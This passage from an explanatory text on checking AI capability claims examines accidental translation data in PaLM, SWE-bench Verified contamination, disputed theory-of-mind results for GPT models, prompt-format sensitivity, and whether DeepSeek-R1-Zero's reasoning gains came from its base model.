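Without examples in the prompt, the smaller model lost 59% of its score and the larger one 8%. With five examples, the losses were 40% and 10%. When the researchers also removed all other text they had identified as bilingual or non-English, the larger model still scored 17.3 without examples. It may have learned from foreign text that the language labels missed, and from similarities between languages that share the Latin alphabet.

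If this trend continues, accidental translations explain only a small part of PaLM's ability, but PaLM is far larger than either test model. The experiment also provides little evidence about Bengali, because the 8-billion-parameter model averaged only 2.6 without examples on the group of less common languages that includes Bengali, even when its training data included the translations.

### What survives of the claim

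The speakers made four different claims, and the evidence treats them differently.

| Claim | Who made it | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody trained the model to know Bengali | CBS, in narration | False: it trained on about 200 million tokens of Bengali |
| The model never saw Bengali sentences with English translations | Pichai, in 2022 | False: a search found about 43,000 pairs |
| The model can translate "all of Bengali" | Manyika | Unsupported: it can translate Wikipedia sentences |
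| Google did not train the model to translate | Post | True of deliberate training, but the model saw translations by accident |

Learning to translate from so little direct teaching is still an achievement. The standard French–English collection that Briakou and colleagues used contains about 41 million sentence pairs, which people gathered for the purpose. Luo, Ratnakar and Foster (2023), in *Prompting PaLM for Translation*, call the ability of such models to translate "remarkable". They also found, as Slator's *Large Language Model Machine Translation* reports, that PaLM translated as fluently as dedicated systems but less accurately, sometimes omitting or inventing information. Those findings cover only languages well represented in PaLM's training data.

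Manyika also said that the thousand-language effort had come about "all of a sudden". Neither he nor the programme compared PaLM with smaller or earlier models, so the broadcast contained no evidence that the ability was new or had appeared suddenly. Bender gave a simpler explanation for the surprise in *Google CEO peddles #AIhype on CBS 60 minutes* (quoted in Bjarnason, 2023), arguing that a system's performance is bound to be surprising when people are kept ignorant of its training data.

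### When the training data contains the answers

A model learns Bengali by reading it, and can then apply what it learned to sentences it has never seen. So the Bengali in PaLM's training data undermines the claim about how the model gained the ability, but not the claim that it has the ability. Contamination is more serious, because if a model has read the answers to a test, a high score may not even show that it has the ability.

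SWE-bench Verified, the test of software repair, is a recent example. Each of its 500 tasks gives a model a description of a real bug in one of 12 open-source projects and the code from before the fix. Automatic tests check the model's solution. OpenAI published this version of the benchmark in August 2024, after engineers screened out faulty tasks, and AI companies widely quoted their scores on it when they launched models. In February 2026, OpenAI stopped reporting its own scores and advised other developers to do the same. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) gives two reasons.

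Many of the automatic tests were faulty. OpenAI took 138 tasks that its o3 model had failed to solve consistently in 64 attempts, and had at least six engineers review each one. The engineers found serious flaws in 59.4% of these tasks, or about 82. This share does not apply to the whole benchmark, because OpenAI picked tasks that its model found hard, but 82 tasks are still 16% of the total. In one, the automatic tests require a function called "get_annotation", a name that does not appear in the task description, so a correct fix that uses another name fails.

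The other reason was contamination. The projects and their original repairs are public, and many developers include the repairs in their training data. OpenAI became suspicious when GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible. One of these required an option that the task description did not ask for. GPT-5.2 wrote in its reasoning that the software's makers had added this option in about version 4.1.

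OpenAI then had GPT-5 question GPT-5.2, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 and Google's Gemini 3 Flash about each task. GPT-5 had the official repair and 15 turns to draw out what the other model had memorized. A separate model checked that GPT-5 had not revealed too much. For some tasks, all three models reproduced the official repair or details of the task description word for word. Claude Opus 4.5 also quoted a programmer's comment from the original code.

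The two faults make each other worse. A faulty test that rejects good solutions but accepts the official one rewards a model for remembering the official one. OpenAI concludes that rising scores increasingly reflect how much of the benchmark a model saw in training. Its evidence shows that the models had seen some of the tasks, but not how much this raised any model's score. The findings are more credible because OpenAI was criticising its own benchmark and presenting evidence against its own model. Epoch AI now marks the benchmark as "Flawed" on its page *SWE-bench Verified*.

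### Checking a claim when the data is secret

Mitchell could check the Bengali claim because Google had published each language's share of the training data, and Briakou's team could search for translations because it had access to the data itself. When a model's training data is secret, outsiders have to rely on indirect evidence.

If the test is public, they can ask the model to recite it, as OpenAI did, which requires only ordinary access to the model. A tester might give the first half of a question and ask for the rest, or give a task's number and ask for the official solution. If the model reproduces a long, distinctive passage exactly, it was almost certainly trained on the text. Hints should be short, because a model can infer a lot from a detailed prompt. A model that recites nothing may still have been trained on the test, since a model can learn from a text without being able to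 quote it.

Some benchmark makers also put a canary string, a unique sequence of characters, in their files so that developers can find the files and remove them from the training data. If a model can reproduce the string, its training data probably included the files or a copy of them.

Better evidence comes from questions that have never been online. OpenAI points to its own GDPval, for which professionals write tasks privately and trained reviewers grade the answers. If a model does well on a public test but much worse on a private one of similar difficulty, contamination may explain its public score. Switching to a newer public test helps less. OpenAI recommends SWE-bench Pro as a replacement but found some contamination there too, though it was rarer and no model reproduced a complete repair from memory.

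Readers depend on the developer for evidence that a model learned a skill without training, and companies differ in how much they disclose. A useful question for the developer is what "not trained" means. It could mean that the training data contained nothing on the subject, that it contained no worked examples of the task, or only that nobody set out to teach the skill. The last is the easiest for a company to establish and the least surprising. The difference also matters in the dispute over how Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview acquired its hacking skill.

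## Theory of mind in GPT-4 and results that change with the prompt

Theory of mind is the ability to work out what other people know, believe and want. In early 2023, Michal Kosinski of Stanford University gave language models tests similar to those psychologists have long used with children, and suggested that the ability had appeared in the models without anyone teaching it. Within weeks, the Harvard psychologist Tomer Ullman changed a few details in the test stories, and the model he tried gave wrong answers. Because the stories are part of the prompt, the dispute is partly about how much a result from one set of prompts can show.

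### How a false-belief task works

A false-belief task tests whether someone can distinguish another person's mistaken belief from the facts. In one of Kosinski's stories, a bag is full of popcorn but is labeled "chocolate". Sam has never seen the bag before and can't see inside it. She reads the label. The model must complete two sentences, one about what is in the bag (popcorn) and one about what Sam believes is in it (chocolate). A model that tracks only the facts will answer "popcorn" both times.

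In other stories, someone moves an object. John puts a cat in a basket and leaves for school. While he is away, Mark moves the cat to a box. When John comes home, he should look for the cat in the basket, because he doesn't know that Mark moved it.

### Two claims from 2023

Kosinski (2023), in *Theory of Mind May Have Spontaneously Emerged in Large Language Models*, tested several models on 40 tasks of these two kinds. Models published before 2020 solved almost none. The first version of GPT-3 solved about 40%, a version from January 2022 solved 70%, and GPT-3.5, from November 2022, solved 90%, about as many as seven-year-old children. GPT-4 solved 95%. Kosinski suggested that the ability may have emerged as a by-product of better language skills. Human writing often describes people with different beliefs, so a model that tracks those beliefs should predict the text better.

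Sébastien Bubeck and colleagues at Microsoft also concluded, in *Sparks of Artificial General Intelligence* (2023), that GPT-4 had a very advanced theory of mind. One of their tests replaced the cat with a computer file that somebody moves from one shared folder to another. They presented the models' answers to a small number of scenarios and did not measure a success rate over a large set of tasks, so their examples show that GPT-4 could solve such problems but not how often it would. They also found that the older ChatGPT did well on the basic tests, which makes these tests poor evidence that the ability was new in GPT-4.

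### Ullman's altered stories

In *Large Language Models Fail on Trivial Alterations to Theory-of-Mind Tasks*, Ullman (2023) wrote four altered versions of a bag story and four of a cat story. In each version, the originally correct answer no longer made sense. He tested GPT-3.5, not GPT-4, and it kept giving the original answer. The table shows the probability GPT-3.5 assigned to that answer when completing a sentence about what the person believes.

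| Change to the story | What the person should now believe | GPT-3.5's answer |
|---|---|---|
| The bag is transparent | Popcorn | Chocolate (95%) |
| Sam can't read | Not chocolate, as far as the label goes | Chocolate (98%) |
| A friend whom Sam believes has told her about the popcorn | Popcorn | Chocolate (97%) |
| Sam filled the bag and wrote the label herself | Popcorn | Chocolate (87%) |
| The cat's containers are transparent | The cat is in the new container | The old container (94%) |
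| The cat is on the containers, not in them | The cat is on the box | The basket (97%) |
| Mark phones John to say he will move the cat | The cat is in the box | The basket (97%) |
| The question is about Mark, who moved the cat | The cat is in the box | The basket (99%) |

The answers also depended on how Ullman asked. With the transparent bag, he tried a second sentence about the snack Sam loves eating and is delighted to have found. GPT-3.5 now favoured popcorn, at 58%. But when the story accidentally had an extra space before one sentence, it favoured chocolate, at 53%.

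Only the extra space is a case of prompt sensitivity in the strict sense, because it changed the prompt without changing the task. The eight alterations changed the facts of the story, so the model's answer should have changed too. A model can fail in either way, and a test for one failure will not detect the other.

Ullman argues that such failures should outweigh a high average score. If a machine gets 100 simple multiplications right but fails completely on 213 × 261, it has probably memorised answers rather than learned to multiply. This is a good argument against a general ability, since a model that kept track of beliefs would be unlikely to expect Mark to have forgotten where he put the cat. But the failures do not show which skill is missing. Ullman acknowledges that GPT-3.5 may have misunderstood the physical scene in the story where the cat is on the containers.

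### Kosinski's reply and stricter test

Kosinski objected that Ullman had altered only two of his 40 tasks, and that a few chosen failures don't show how often a model fails. He also argued that a model may get the transparent bag wrong because it doesn't understand transparency. *Dissecting the Ullman Variations with a SCALPEL* (Pi, Vadaparty and Bergen, 2024) supports this explanation. They modified the transparent-bag story step by step and concluded that models often failed to infer that someone who sees a transparent container will recognise what is in it. According to *Understanding Large Language Models* (2026), later researchers removed many of the errors on Ullman's stories by stating such implications in the text. However, transparency can't explain the mistake about Mark, because that story has no transparent containers.

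Kosinski also made his test harder and credited his critics with helping him improve it. In his revised paper, *Evaluating Large Language Models in Theory of Mind Tasks*, each false-belief story comes with three control stories in which the person's belief is true. For example, Sam might look inside the bag, or the label might be correct. Kosinski then reversed all four stories by swapping chocolate and popcorn. A model had to complete two sentences for each of the eight stories and solved the task only if it got all 16 right, so it could no longer succeed by always assuming that the person is mistaken.

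| Model | Tasks solved in the 2023 preprint | Tasks solved in the revised test |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3, January 2022 version | 70% | 5% |
| GPT-3.5, November 2022 version | 90% | 20% |
| GPT-4 | 95% | 75% |

The claim about GPT-3.5 mostly fails. GPT-3.5's score fell from 90% to 60% when Kosinski revised the stories at his reviewers' request, and to 20% when he added the controls. The claim about GPT-4 is better supported. GPT-4 scored 75%, which Kosinski compares with the performance of six-year-olds. The comparison may even be unfair to GPT-4, because studies of children rarely use such strict scoring. GPT-4 solved 90% of the tasks about containers with misleading labels but only 60% of those about moved objects.

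The revised scores look more like a sudden jump than the original ones did, but each task requires 16 correct answers, which has the same effect as scoring long answers by exact match. If we roughly assume that errors are independent, a model would need to get 83% of the sentences right to solve 5% of the tasks, 90% to solve 20%, and 98% to solve 75%. A modest improvement on single sentences could therefore produce most of the rise.

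In *Do large language models have a theory of mind?*, a letter responding to Kosinski's study, Pang, Pang and colleagues (2025) nevertheless treat the jump as a sign that developers had trained or engineered newer models to solve such tasks, though they have no direct evidence of this. They suggest testing models with transparent containers, which Kosinski's controls do not include. If a model wrongly inferred a false belief, they would regard that as a sign of explicit training. But work by Pi and colleagues suggests another reason for that mistake, so the test alone could not show whether a model had been explicitly trained.

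Kosinski's evidence about the ability's origin is also limited. An assistant wrote the original stories in August 2021, and he reports that the models' training data predated September 2021. The models are therefore unlikely to have read these exact stories, but they had certainly read similar ones. Kosinski accepts this and says it is central to his argument, because he believes models learn to track beliefs from such stories. By "spontaneously" he meant that nobody had set out to teach the ability. The published version, *Evaluating large language models in theory of mind tasks* (2024), drops that word from the title and calls the ability a possible "unintended by-product" of better language skills.

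### Comparisons with people

In *Testing theory of mind in large language models and humans* (2024), James Strachan and colleagues compared GPT and LLaMA2 models with 1,907 people on a wider range of tests. GPT-4 matched or beat people at understanding false beliefs, indirect requests and misdirection. It did worse at detecting a faux pas, where someone says something hurtful or awkward without realising it. LLaMA2 seemed to beat people on this test.

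Follow-up experiments contradicted the obvious interpretation of both faux pas results. Strachan and colleagues varied how likely it was that the speaker knew the relevant fact. They found that LLaMA2's success may have come from a tendency to assume the speaker didn't know, which is the right answer in a faux pas story. GPT-4 could make the necessary inference but tended not to commit to a conclusion. A single set of questions would have given a misleading ranking of the two models.

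The human baseline varies as well. *Traces of Social Competence in Large Language Models* (2026) takes its baseline from an earlier study in which people answered 83% of false-belief questions correctly. In *CogBattery* (2026), people answered 98% of such questions correctly. A model that scored 90% would be above the human baseline in the first paper and below it in the second.

### Newer models on altered stories

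Strong models no longer make most of the errors reported in 2023. In *Reasoning Promotes Robustness in Theory of Mind Tasks*, de Haan, van der Putten and van Duijn (2026) wrote two new stories for each of seven of Ullman's alterations, because the originals might have been in newer models' training data. They tested GPT-5, Claude, DeepSeek-R1 and Grok 3 Mini, all of which can reason in writing before answering. All four got full marks on the transparent bag stories, except that Grok got a half mark on one.

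Two alterations of the moved-object story remained difficult. When the containers were transparent, GPT-5 got half marks and the other models got none. No model got any marks when the object was on the containers instead of in them. In one of these stories, Adu leaves a flower on a chest and Lin moves it to a suitcase while Adu is out. Claude called this a "classic false belief task" and predicted that Adu would look on the chest. De Haan and colleagues count this as wrong because Adu would see the flower as soon as he returned. They suggest that solving the problem requires picturing the scene. Adu might arguably still glance at the chest first. Two stories per alteration are also too few to estimate a failure rate.

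Claude earned 10 of 14 points with its written reasoning on and 7 with it off. De Haan and colleagues conclude that reasoning mainly helps models find the right answer more consistently, and does not give them a new way of thinking about minds. This is plausible, but the researchers did not test the base models, so the experiment can't separate the two explanations.

Results on more standard stories also differ widely between models. In a March 2026 paper in *Proceedings of the 2nd Workshop on Advancing Artificial Intelligence*, researchers asked models how likely a character was to look in each of several containers. In every condition, GPT-5 gave close to 100% to the container that matched the character's belief. The older GPT-4o gave it 43% in one condition and about 77% in others. *CogBattery* reports an average of 77% on false-belief stories for 54 models, but only nine of them had 27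 billion parameters or more, so the average is weak evidence about leading models.

A harder test requires models to use their understanding of beliefs. Slater, Mecattaf and colleagues (2026), in *Theory of Mind and Persuasion Beyond Conversation*, asked models to give characters specified beliefs by moving objects and sending the characters from room to room. To give Liam a false belief about an object's location, for instance, a model had to keep him from seeing it move. GPT-5 succeeded on about 80% of 600 tasks and was the only one of six models to beat the human participants. Its success varied more with the story's setting, such as a hotel or a hospital, than theirs did. The comparison is not exact, because people used a click-and-drag display and had to pass two screening tasks first.

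*Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) describes experiments on two small models in which researchers could identify a character's belief from the models' internal activity, separately from what was actually true. When they changed that activity, the models' answers to belief questions changed too. This suggests that the answers depend on some representation of beliefs, though the paper also warns that even leading models remain brittle when testers make simple changes to the tasks.

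### What worked examples and instruction tuning add

The prompt can also teach the model part of an ability. *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* describes in-context learning, in which a model learns a new task from information in the prompt, often a few worked examples, without changing its parameters. If a model can do a task only after seeing five solved examples, it is hard to tell how much of the skill it already had.

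In *Are Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models just In-Context Learning?* (2024), Sheng Lu and colleagues compared models with and without worked examples in the prompt, and with and without instruction tuning, which is later training on written instructions. They ran more than 1,000 experiments on tasks that included many from the original lists of emergent abilities. Without either kind of help, few of the supposed emergent abilities remained, and none of those was evidence of reasoning. Lu and colleagues attributed them to memory and knowledge of language. They argue that instruction tuning helps because it lets a model use in-context learning even when the prompt contains no examples.

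Their result weakens the claim that larger models acquire many separate reasoning skills on their own. It doesn't show that models with worked examples or instruction tuning lack those skills, and the largest models they tested are now old. In-context learning also came from next-word prediction, without developers teaching it task by task. A company could fairly say that its model can reason when given examples, but it should not present the score with examples as evidence of what the model does unaided.

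### How far formatting moves a score

The layout of a prompt can change a model's accuracy even when the content stays the same. A tester might write "Question:" or "QUESTION", put the answer on a new line, or separate the options with commas. In *Quantifying Language Models' Sensitivity to Spurious Features in Prompt Design*, Sclar, Choi and colleagues (2023) tried many such formats on open models, with a few worked examples in the prompt. In the most extreme case, LLaMA-2-13B's accuracy differed by 76 percentage points between formats. Larger models, more examples and instruction tuning did not remove this sensitivity.

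A format that suited one model often did not suit another, so giving a new model and an older one the same prompt does not make the comparison fair.

*Flaw or Artifact?* (2025) argues that much of this sensitivity to the prompt comes from the scoring. Suppose the expected answer is "B" and a model writes "the second option". A program that looks for the letter will mark this wrong, and if a small change to the prompt leads the model to write "B", its ability will appear to improve. The researchers tested seven models on six benchmarks with 12 prompt templates. When another language model judged the answers by their meaning, scores varied much less between prompts and the ranking of the models was more stable.

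This is a good reason to read the answers before concluding that a model is unreliable. Kosinski's program checked the first word of each answer, and he reviewed the irregular ones by hand, accepting "colorful, vibrant leaflets" where the program expected "leaflets". But rigid matching cannot explain Ullman's results. For example, GPT-3.5 completed a sentence about a transparent bag with "chocolate", which even a more flexible judge would have marked wrong.

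A model's average score can also stay stable across prompts while its results on individual questions change. *Measured or Real?* (2026) tested 15 models on 2,365 easy science questions with 32 combinations of wording, option order and number of worked examples. It measured, on a scale from 0 to 1, how reliably one combination identifies the questions that are hard for a model. With a single combination, reliability was at most 0.65 for any model. Averaging over all 32 raised it to at least 0.85 for every model that did better than guessing. A list of a model's failures under one prompt, such as a critic might publish, is therefore a poor guide to its failures under another.

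### How consistent leading models are now

The best recent measure of this kind is *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026), by researchers at Google. It has 544 prompts that most people would find easy, such as counting the mugs in a picture that aren't steaming. The prompts come in families of four close variants. The researchers ran each prompt several times on each of 18 models.

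The five best models answered between 96% and 98% of the prompts correctly on a single try. When they had to answer correctly across repeated tries and all the variants in a family, they averaged 86%, ranging from 81% to 92%. All five scored 100% when credit required only one success in four tries, so they could solve every family of problems but did not do so every time. The gap was far larger for weaker models, reaching 80 percentage points for one.

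Chance explains part of the fall. A model that is right 97% of the time, with errors occurring at random, will be right four times in a row only about 89% of the time. The lower figure therefore doesn't prove that models are sensitive to wording, but it is still more relevant to someone who wants to use a model for the same job every day.

Kelly and colleagues also chose questions that were hard for AI, keeping a starting question only if at least one of five models got it wrong at least once in four tries. Leading models would probably be more consistent on easy questions picked at random. Visual perception accounted for 73% of the wrong answers, and extra reasoning helped much less with visual perception than with text, so the 86% should not be read as a score for stories like Sam's.

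### A test with several wordings

A reader with access to a model can check a claimed ability in an afternoon. The first step is to write ten differently worded versions of each of about 50 questions, keeping the correct answer the same. Another model can draft them, but somebody has to check that the meaning has not changed. *The LALA Benchmark* (2026), a test of literary and linguistic analysis, used a model to write almost all of its 2,131 rewordings and left out 14 of its 236 questions because they had no acceptable rewordings.

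Ten wordings are usually enough for a fairly stable average. If one wording has a reliability of r, the average over k wordings has a reliability of kr / (1 + (k − 1)r). With r = 0.5, ten wordings give 0.91. It helps to score the answers by meaning and to run each wording in a new conversation so that earlier answers can't influence later ones.

Then report three figures: the mean over all the wordings, the range from the lowest score to the highest, and a worst case. The worst case can be the share of questions that the model gets right in every wording. An invented model might produce these results:

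| Measure | Result |
|---|---|
| Score with the company's own wording | 92% |
| Mean over ten wordings | 86% |
| Range over ten wordings | 74% to 94% |
| Questions right in all ten wordings | 60% |

The company's 92% is a true result, but it is close to the best of the ten. The mean is a fairer estimate of what a new user would see, and the 60% measures how often the user could rely on the answer however they asked. Running the company's wording ten times unchanged would show how much of the range is due to chance. If those scores vary just as widely, differences in wording don't explain the range.

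Evaluators testing an ability such as theory of mind should add some stories in which a changed fact reverses the correct answer, and score them separately. If GPT-3.5 had said "basket" on all ten rewordings of the cat story, it would have looked very consistent. Only a story in which John knows about the move could show whether it would say "basket" even when that answer is wrong.

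## DeepSeek-R1's "aha moment" compared with its base model

In January 2025, the Chinese company DeepSeek announced that one of its models had learned to question and correct its own reasoning without being shown how. DeepSeek called the change an "aha moment" and credited it to reinforcement learning. An obvious check is to see what the base model could do before that training, and outsiders could do this because DeepSeek had published the base model.

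### Rewards for right answers

DeepSeek-V3-Base has 671 billion parameters and was trained only to predict text. Developers normally train such a model on worked examples of good answers before starting reinforcement learning. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) explains that DeepSeek skipped that step and went straight to reinforcement learning to produce DeepSeek-R1-Zero. The better-known DeepSeek-R1 did learn from worked examples, so the claim about untaught reasoning depends on R1-Zero.

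During training, R1-Zero wrote a group of responses to each maths, coding or logic question. A program rewarded responses for reaching the right result and for separating the reasoning from the final answer. GRPO (group relative policy optimization) then made responses with above-average rewards for their group more likely and those with below-average rewards less likely. DeepSeek did not reward any particular way of solving a problem, but its prompt told the model to reason before answering.

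AIME 2024 is a set of 30 problems from a competition for American high-school students. R1-Zero's average score on a single answer rose from 15.6% to 71.0%. When DeepSeek took the most common of 64 answers to each problem, the score was 86.7%. The model's reasoning also grew from hundreds of tokens to thousands.

DeepSeek reported that behaviours such as reflection "arise spontaneously" and that the model "autonomously develops advanced problem-solving strategies". Its evidence for the aha moment was a single example. Partway through an algebra problem, an intermediate version of the model wrote "Wait, wait. Wait. That's an aha moment I can flag here" and went back to the start.

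### What the Nature version changed

Nature published the research later in 2025. DeepSeek's revised *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) gives a higher final AIME score of 77.9% and links the aha moment to a sudden increase in the model's use of the word "wait". The Nature supplement, *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning* (2025), adds counts of ten words that suggest reflection, including "mistake", "check" and "but". Their combined count rose gradually to five to seven times its starting level. "Wait" hardly appeared at first, appeared occasionally between training steps 4,000 and 7,000, and spiked after step 8,000.

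These counts are better evidence than one example, but at about the same time, DeepSeek doubled the maximum answer length (from 32,768 to 65,536 tokens, at step 8,200). The revised paper attributes a jump in both score and answer length to this change, which may also partly explain the spikes in "wait".

The revision also attributes more of the model's reasoning ability to the base model. V3-Base was trained on a large amount of worked reasoning from the web, and some of those pages contained many answers written by OpenAI's models. DeepSeek says it did not include such answers deliberately. In this account, the base model can already produce plausible solutions, and reinforcement learning finds the good ones and makes them more likely. Scientific American's *Secrets of DeepSeek AI Model Revealed in Landmark Paper* (2025) still repeated the company's simpler account, in which the model "learnt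 its own reasoning-like strategies" from rewards for correct answers.

### Self-checking before reinforcement learning

Researchers had already noticed self-checking in the smaller base models used in attempts to replicate R1-Zero. In *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training*, Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025) tested V3-Base itself. They gave it 500 competition problems from the MATH dataset, using DeepSeek's own prompt template, and looked for signs of reflection in its answers.

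To find self-reflection, the researchers searched answers for phrases such as "recheck" and "think again", and had another language model judge each answer. Neither method was reliable alone. For example, the phrase search flagged an answer that said "check again" only because it was trying one number after another. Using both methods together, they found that V3-Base already reflected on its work fairly often. In one answer it wrote "\*awkward silence\* Wait, I'm overthinking" and tried again.

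V3-Base already checked its own work before reinforcement learning, though R1-Zero did so more often. It is also unclear how much the habit helped. Liu and colleagues took questions on which R1-Zero had reflected at least once in eight tries, sampled 100 answers to each, and compared the answers with and without reflection. On nearly half of the questions, the answers with reflection were no more accurate. Reflection could still be useful, since a model may reflect mostly when an attempt is already going badly.

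The same team measured answer length. Correct answers averaged 621 characters for V3-Base and 4,965 for R1-Zero, and wrong answers averaged 1,039 and 8,206. Both grew about eightfold. DeepSeek's count of reflective words rose by less than that, so longer answers alone might explain the increase, although the two teams may have used different questions.

### Finding the right "before" score

R1-Zero's improvement in maths was large, but its size depends on the baseline. ARC Prize, which runs a reasoning benchmark called ARC-AGI, wrote that R1-Zero had reached 71% on AIME from about 40% for "the base DeepSeek V3". That 40% was the score of DeepSeek-V3, a chatbot that had been through instruction training and some reinforcement learning. The actual base model, V3-Base, scored 15.6%, so reinforcement learning added about 55 percentage points, rather than the 31 implied by ARC Prize's comparison.

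A base model can also score badly because the prompt doesn't suit it. Liu and colleagues tested Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B on five maths benchmarks. It averaged 7.9% with DeepSeek's template, 24.2% with a template made for Qwen's maths models, and 33.1% with the bare question. Reinforcement learning then brought it to about 40% whichever prompt they used, so the same training could appear to add 32 points or 7, depending on the prompt. The template probably didn't lower R1-Zero's starting score in this way, because V3-Base was more likely to answer the question at all with DeepSeek's template than without one.

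### How a training formula can lengthen answers

Developers often take longer answers as a sign that a model is learning to reason. Liu and colleagues traced part of this growth in length to a bias in the GRPO formula. In the version they analysed, each token in an answer receives a training signal of A / L, where L is the answer's length in tokens. A, the answer's advantage, is its reward minus the group's average, divided by the group's standard deviation. A wrong answer has a negative advantage, so training makes its tokens less likely.

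Suppose two wrong answers each have an advantage of −1. If the first has 100 tokens, each token receives a signal of −0.01. If the second has 1,000, each receives only −0.001. Training therefore discourages long wrong answers less strongly than short ones. For correct answers, the bias favours short ones. A model that often fails can drift towards longer answers even when the extra text does not help. Dividing by the standard deviation adds another bias by giving more weight to questions that the model gets almost always right or almost always wrong.

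Liu and colleagues removed both divisions from the formula and trained a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model with each version. Answers grew longer under both as rewards rose, but under the original formula they kept growing after rewards began rising more slowly. The corrected formula prevented this and made wrong answers much shorter, without reducing accuracy.

The experiment shows that longer answers can be partly a side effect of the training method, but it doesn't show how much of the growth in R1-Zero's answer length came from this effect. DeepSeek's published formula for R1-Zero does not divide by answer length, unlike the version Liu and colleagues analysed, which comes from an earlier DeepSeek paper. That doesn't rule out the effect in R1-Zero, because training code can differ from the published formula. Liu and colleagues found division by answer length in five public programs for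 a related algorithm whose formula doesn't include it.

### What pass@k adds

A higher score on single answers can mean that a model solves problems it never could before, or that it more reliably solves problems it used to solve occasionally. Pass@k, the chance that at least one of k sampled answers is correct, can help distinguish the two. It equals the average single-answer score at k = 1 and comes closer to the share of problems the model can solve at all when k is large.

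If each answer to a problem is right with probability p, then pass@k is 1 − (1 − p)^k. Testers don't know p, and a single batch of k answers gives only a yes or a no for each problem. They get a steadier estimate by sampling a larger number of answers, n, counting the correct ones, c, and calculating:

pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

Here C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k answers from n, so the fraction is the share of possible batches that contain no correct answer. If 2 of 10 answers are correct and k is 3, then 56 of the 120 possible batches contain none, and pass@3 is 53%. A benchmark's score is the average over its problems.

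The next table shows how quickly small chances add up.

| Chance that one answer is right | Pass@1 | Pass@16 | Pass@256 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained model, 60% | 60% | Almost 100% | Almost 100% |
| Base model, 2% | 2% | 28% | 99% |
| Lucky guesser, 1% | 1% | 15% | 92% |
| Random guesser on AIME, 0.1% | 0.1% | 1.6% | 23% |

When each model gets one try per problem, the trained model seems to have an ability that the base model lacks, but with 256 tries they score almost the same. Training made each try 30 times as likely to succeed, though the base model could already find the solution.

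In the third row, a program that can't do mathematics but guesses correctly 1% of the time also reaches 92%. A high pass@256 therefore shows that a base model can solve a problem only if the score is well above what guessing would achieve with the same number of tries.

### Base models that overtake trained ones

In *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) used pass@k to compare Qwen and Llama models with up to 32 billion parameters before and after reinforcement learning. The tests covered maths, coding and visual problems. The trained models scored higher when k was small, but the base models usually overtook them as k rose into the tens or hundreds. On Minerva, a set of science and maths problems, the 32-billion-parameter base model scored about nine points higher than its trained version at k = 128.

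One experiment followed a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model through training and tested it on 821 hard maths problems it had not trained on.

| Training steps | Pass@1 | Pass@256 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (base model) | 10.2% | 69.1% |
| 150 | 25.1% | 68.3% |
| 300 | 27.1% | 66.6% |
| 450 | 28.3% | 63.9% |

The model became almost three times as likely to solve a problem on one try, but it could solve fewer problems when given 256 tries. Yue and colleagues suggest that training concentrates the model on methods that have earned rewards, so it explores fewer alternatives. Raising the temperature to restore variety helped a little, but the base model still did better.

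The researchers also needed to show that the base models were not just guessing. On AIME, they sampled up to 1,024 answers per problem. AIME answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so a program guessing at random 1,024 times per problem would find the right answer to about 64% of them, or 19 of the 30. The 7-billion-parameter base model solved 23, and its trained version solved 19. Language models don't guess in this way, but raw counts this close to chance are weak evidence about either model.

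Yue and colleagues therefore removed AIME problems that the base model could sometimes get right without any reasoning. The remaining 18 problems showed a similar pattern. The researchers also read the correct answers to the hardest problems. The base model had solved seven of these, and for five of the six that the researchers could judge, at least one answer had valid reasoning. The coding results are more convincing, because a program is very unlikely to pass a full set of tests by luck, and the base models overtook the trained ones there as well. In a sample of coding problems, the base model solved 23 and the trained model solved 20, one of which the base model had missed.

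Comparing a model's pass@k with its base model's can detect new abilities when the model gains them. A 7-billion-parameter Qwen model trained on DeepSeek-R1's written solutions, instead of with rewards, had a clearly higher pass@k than its base model at every k plotted.

The results are less uniform than the paper's summary suggests. On MATH500, an easier test, models trained with each of the six reinforcement learning algorithms that Yue and colleagues compared were still slightly ahead of the base model at k = 256, though every model solved over 96% of the problems. The scores at the largest k are also the least certain, because they set n equal to that k. The estimator loses its advantage there, since one correct answer makes a problem count as fully solved. Their evidence that the base models could have written the trained models' solutions comes from only two problems.

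Work from 2026 mostly supports the view that short training brings out abilities a model already has. *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) looked at 29 school maths problems that a small Qwen model got wrong before training and right afterwards. Given 64 tries at each, the untrained model solved all 29. Much of the gain from short training came from better formatting, while longer training added a modest improvement in reasoning. *Beyond Reasoning* (2026) found a similar pattern for factual questions, with the trained models' lead narrowing as the number of tries per question approached 256. It concludes that training mainly made it easier for the models to retrieve facts they already held.

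*What Broke & Why* (2026) goes further and concludes that reinforcement learning lets a model solve "essentially no problems" that its base model couldn't. Its evidence is a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model whose pass@1 rose by 2.1 points while its pass@64 fell from 0.667 to 0.633. On a 30-problem test, those pass@64 scores would be 20 problems and 19, so the fall could be a single problem, which is too little to support such a broad conclusion.

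### When reinforcement learning builds something new

One argument for a hard limit comes from how GRPO works. If every answer in a group is wrong, every reward equals the average, so every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the question. *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026), a survey, cites a formal proof that methods of this kind make no progress if the base model never produces a correct answer, though it calls the wider debate unresolved.

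However, a model can learn skills from easier questions and use them on harder ones. Suppose a problem takes ten steps and the base model gets each step right 30% of the time. If the steps are independent, it will solve the whole problem about six times in a million. If practice on shorter problems raises its accuracy on each step to 95%, it will solve the whole problem 60% of the time. The base model could already have produced the solution, but it would have needed more than 100,000 tries for an even chance of finding it, so calling the improvement "greater reliability" stretches the term.

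Abdulsalam, Patel and Saxe (2026), in *How New Reasoning Strategies Emerge in RL Post-Training*, observed a similar process in an artificial setting. They trained a model from scratch on chains of simple symbol replacements, so they knew everything it had seen, and then used reinforcement learning that rewarded only correct final answers. The resulting model solved new problems that the earlier version rarely solved, even with far more tries. It first became better at single replacements, then combined several into valid shortcuts that it reused. This happened only if the first stage of training had organised the simple steps into procedures that reinforcement learning could compress.

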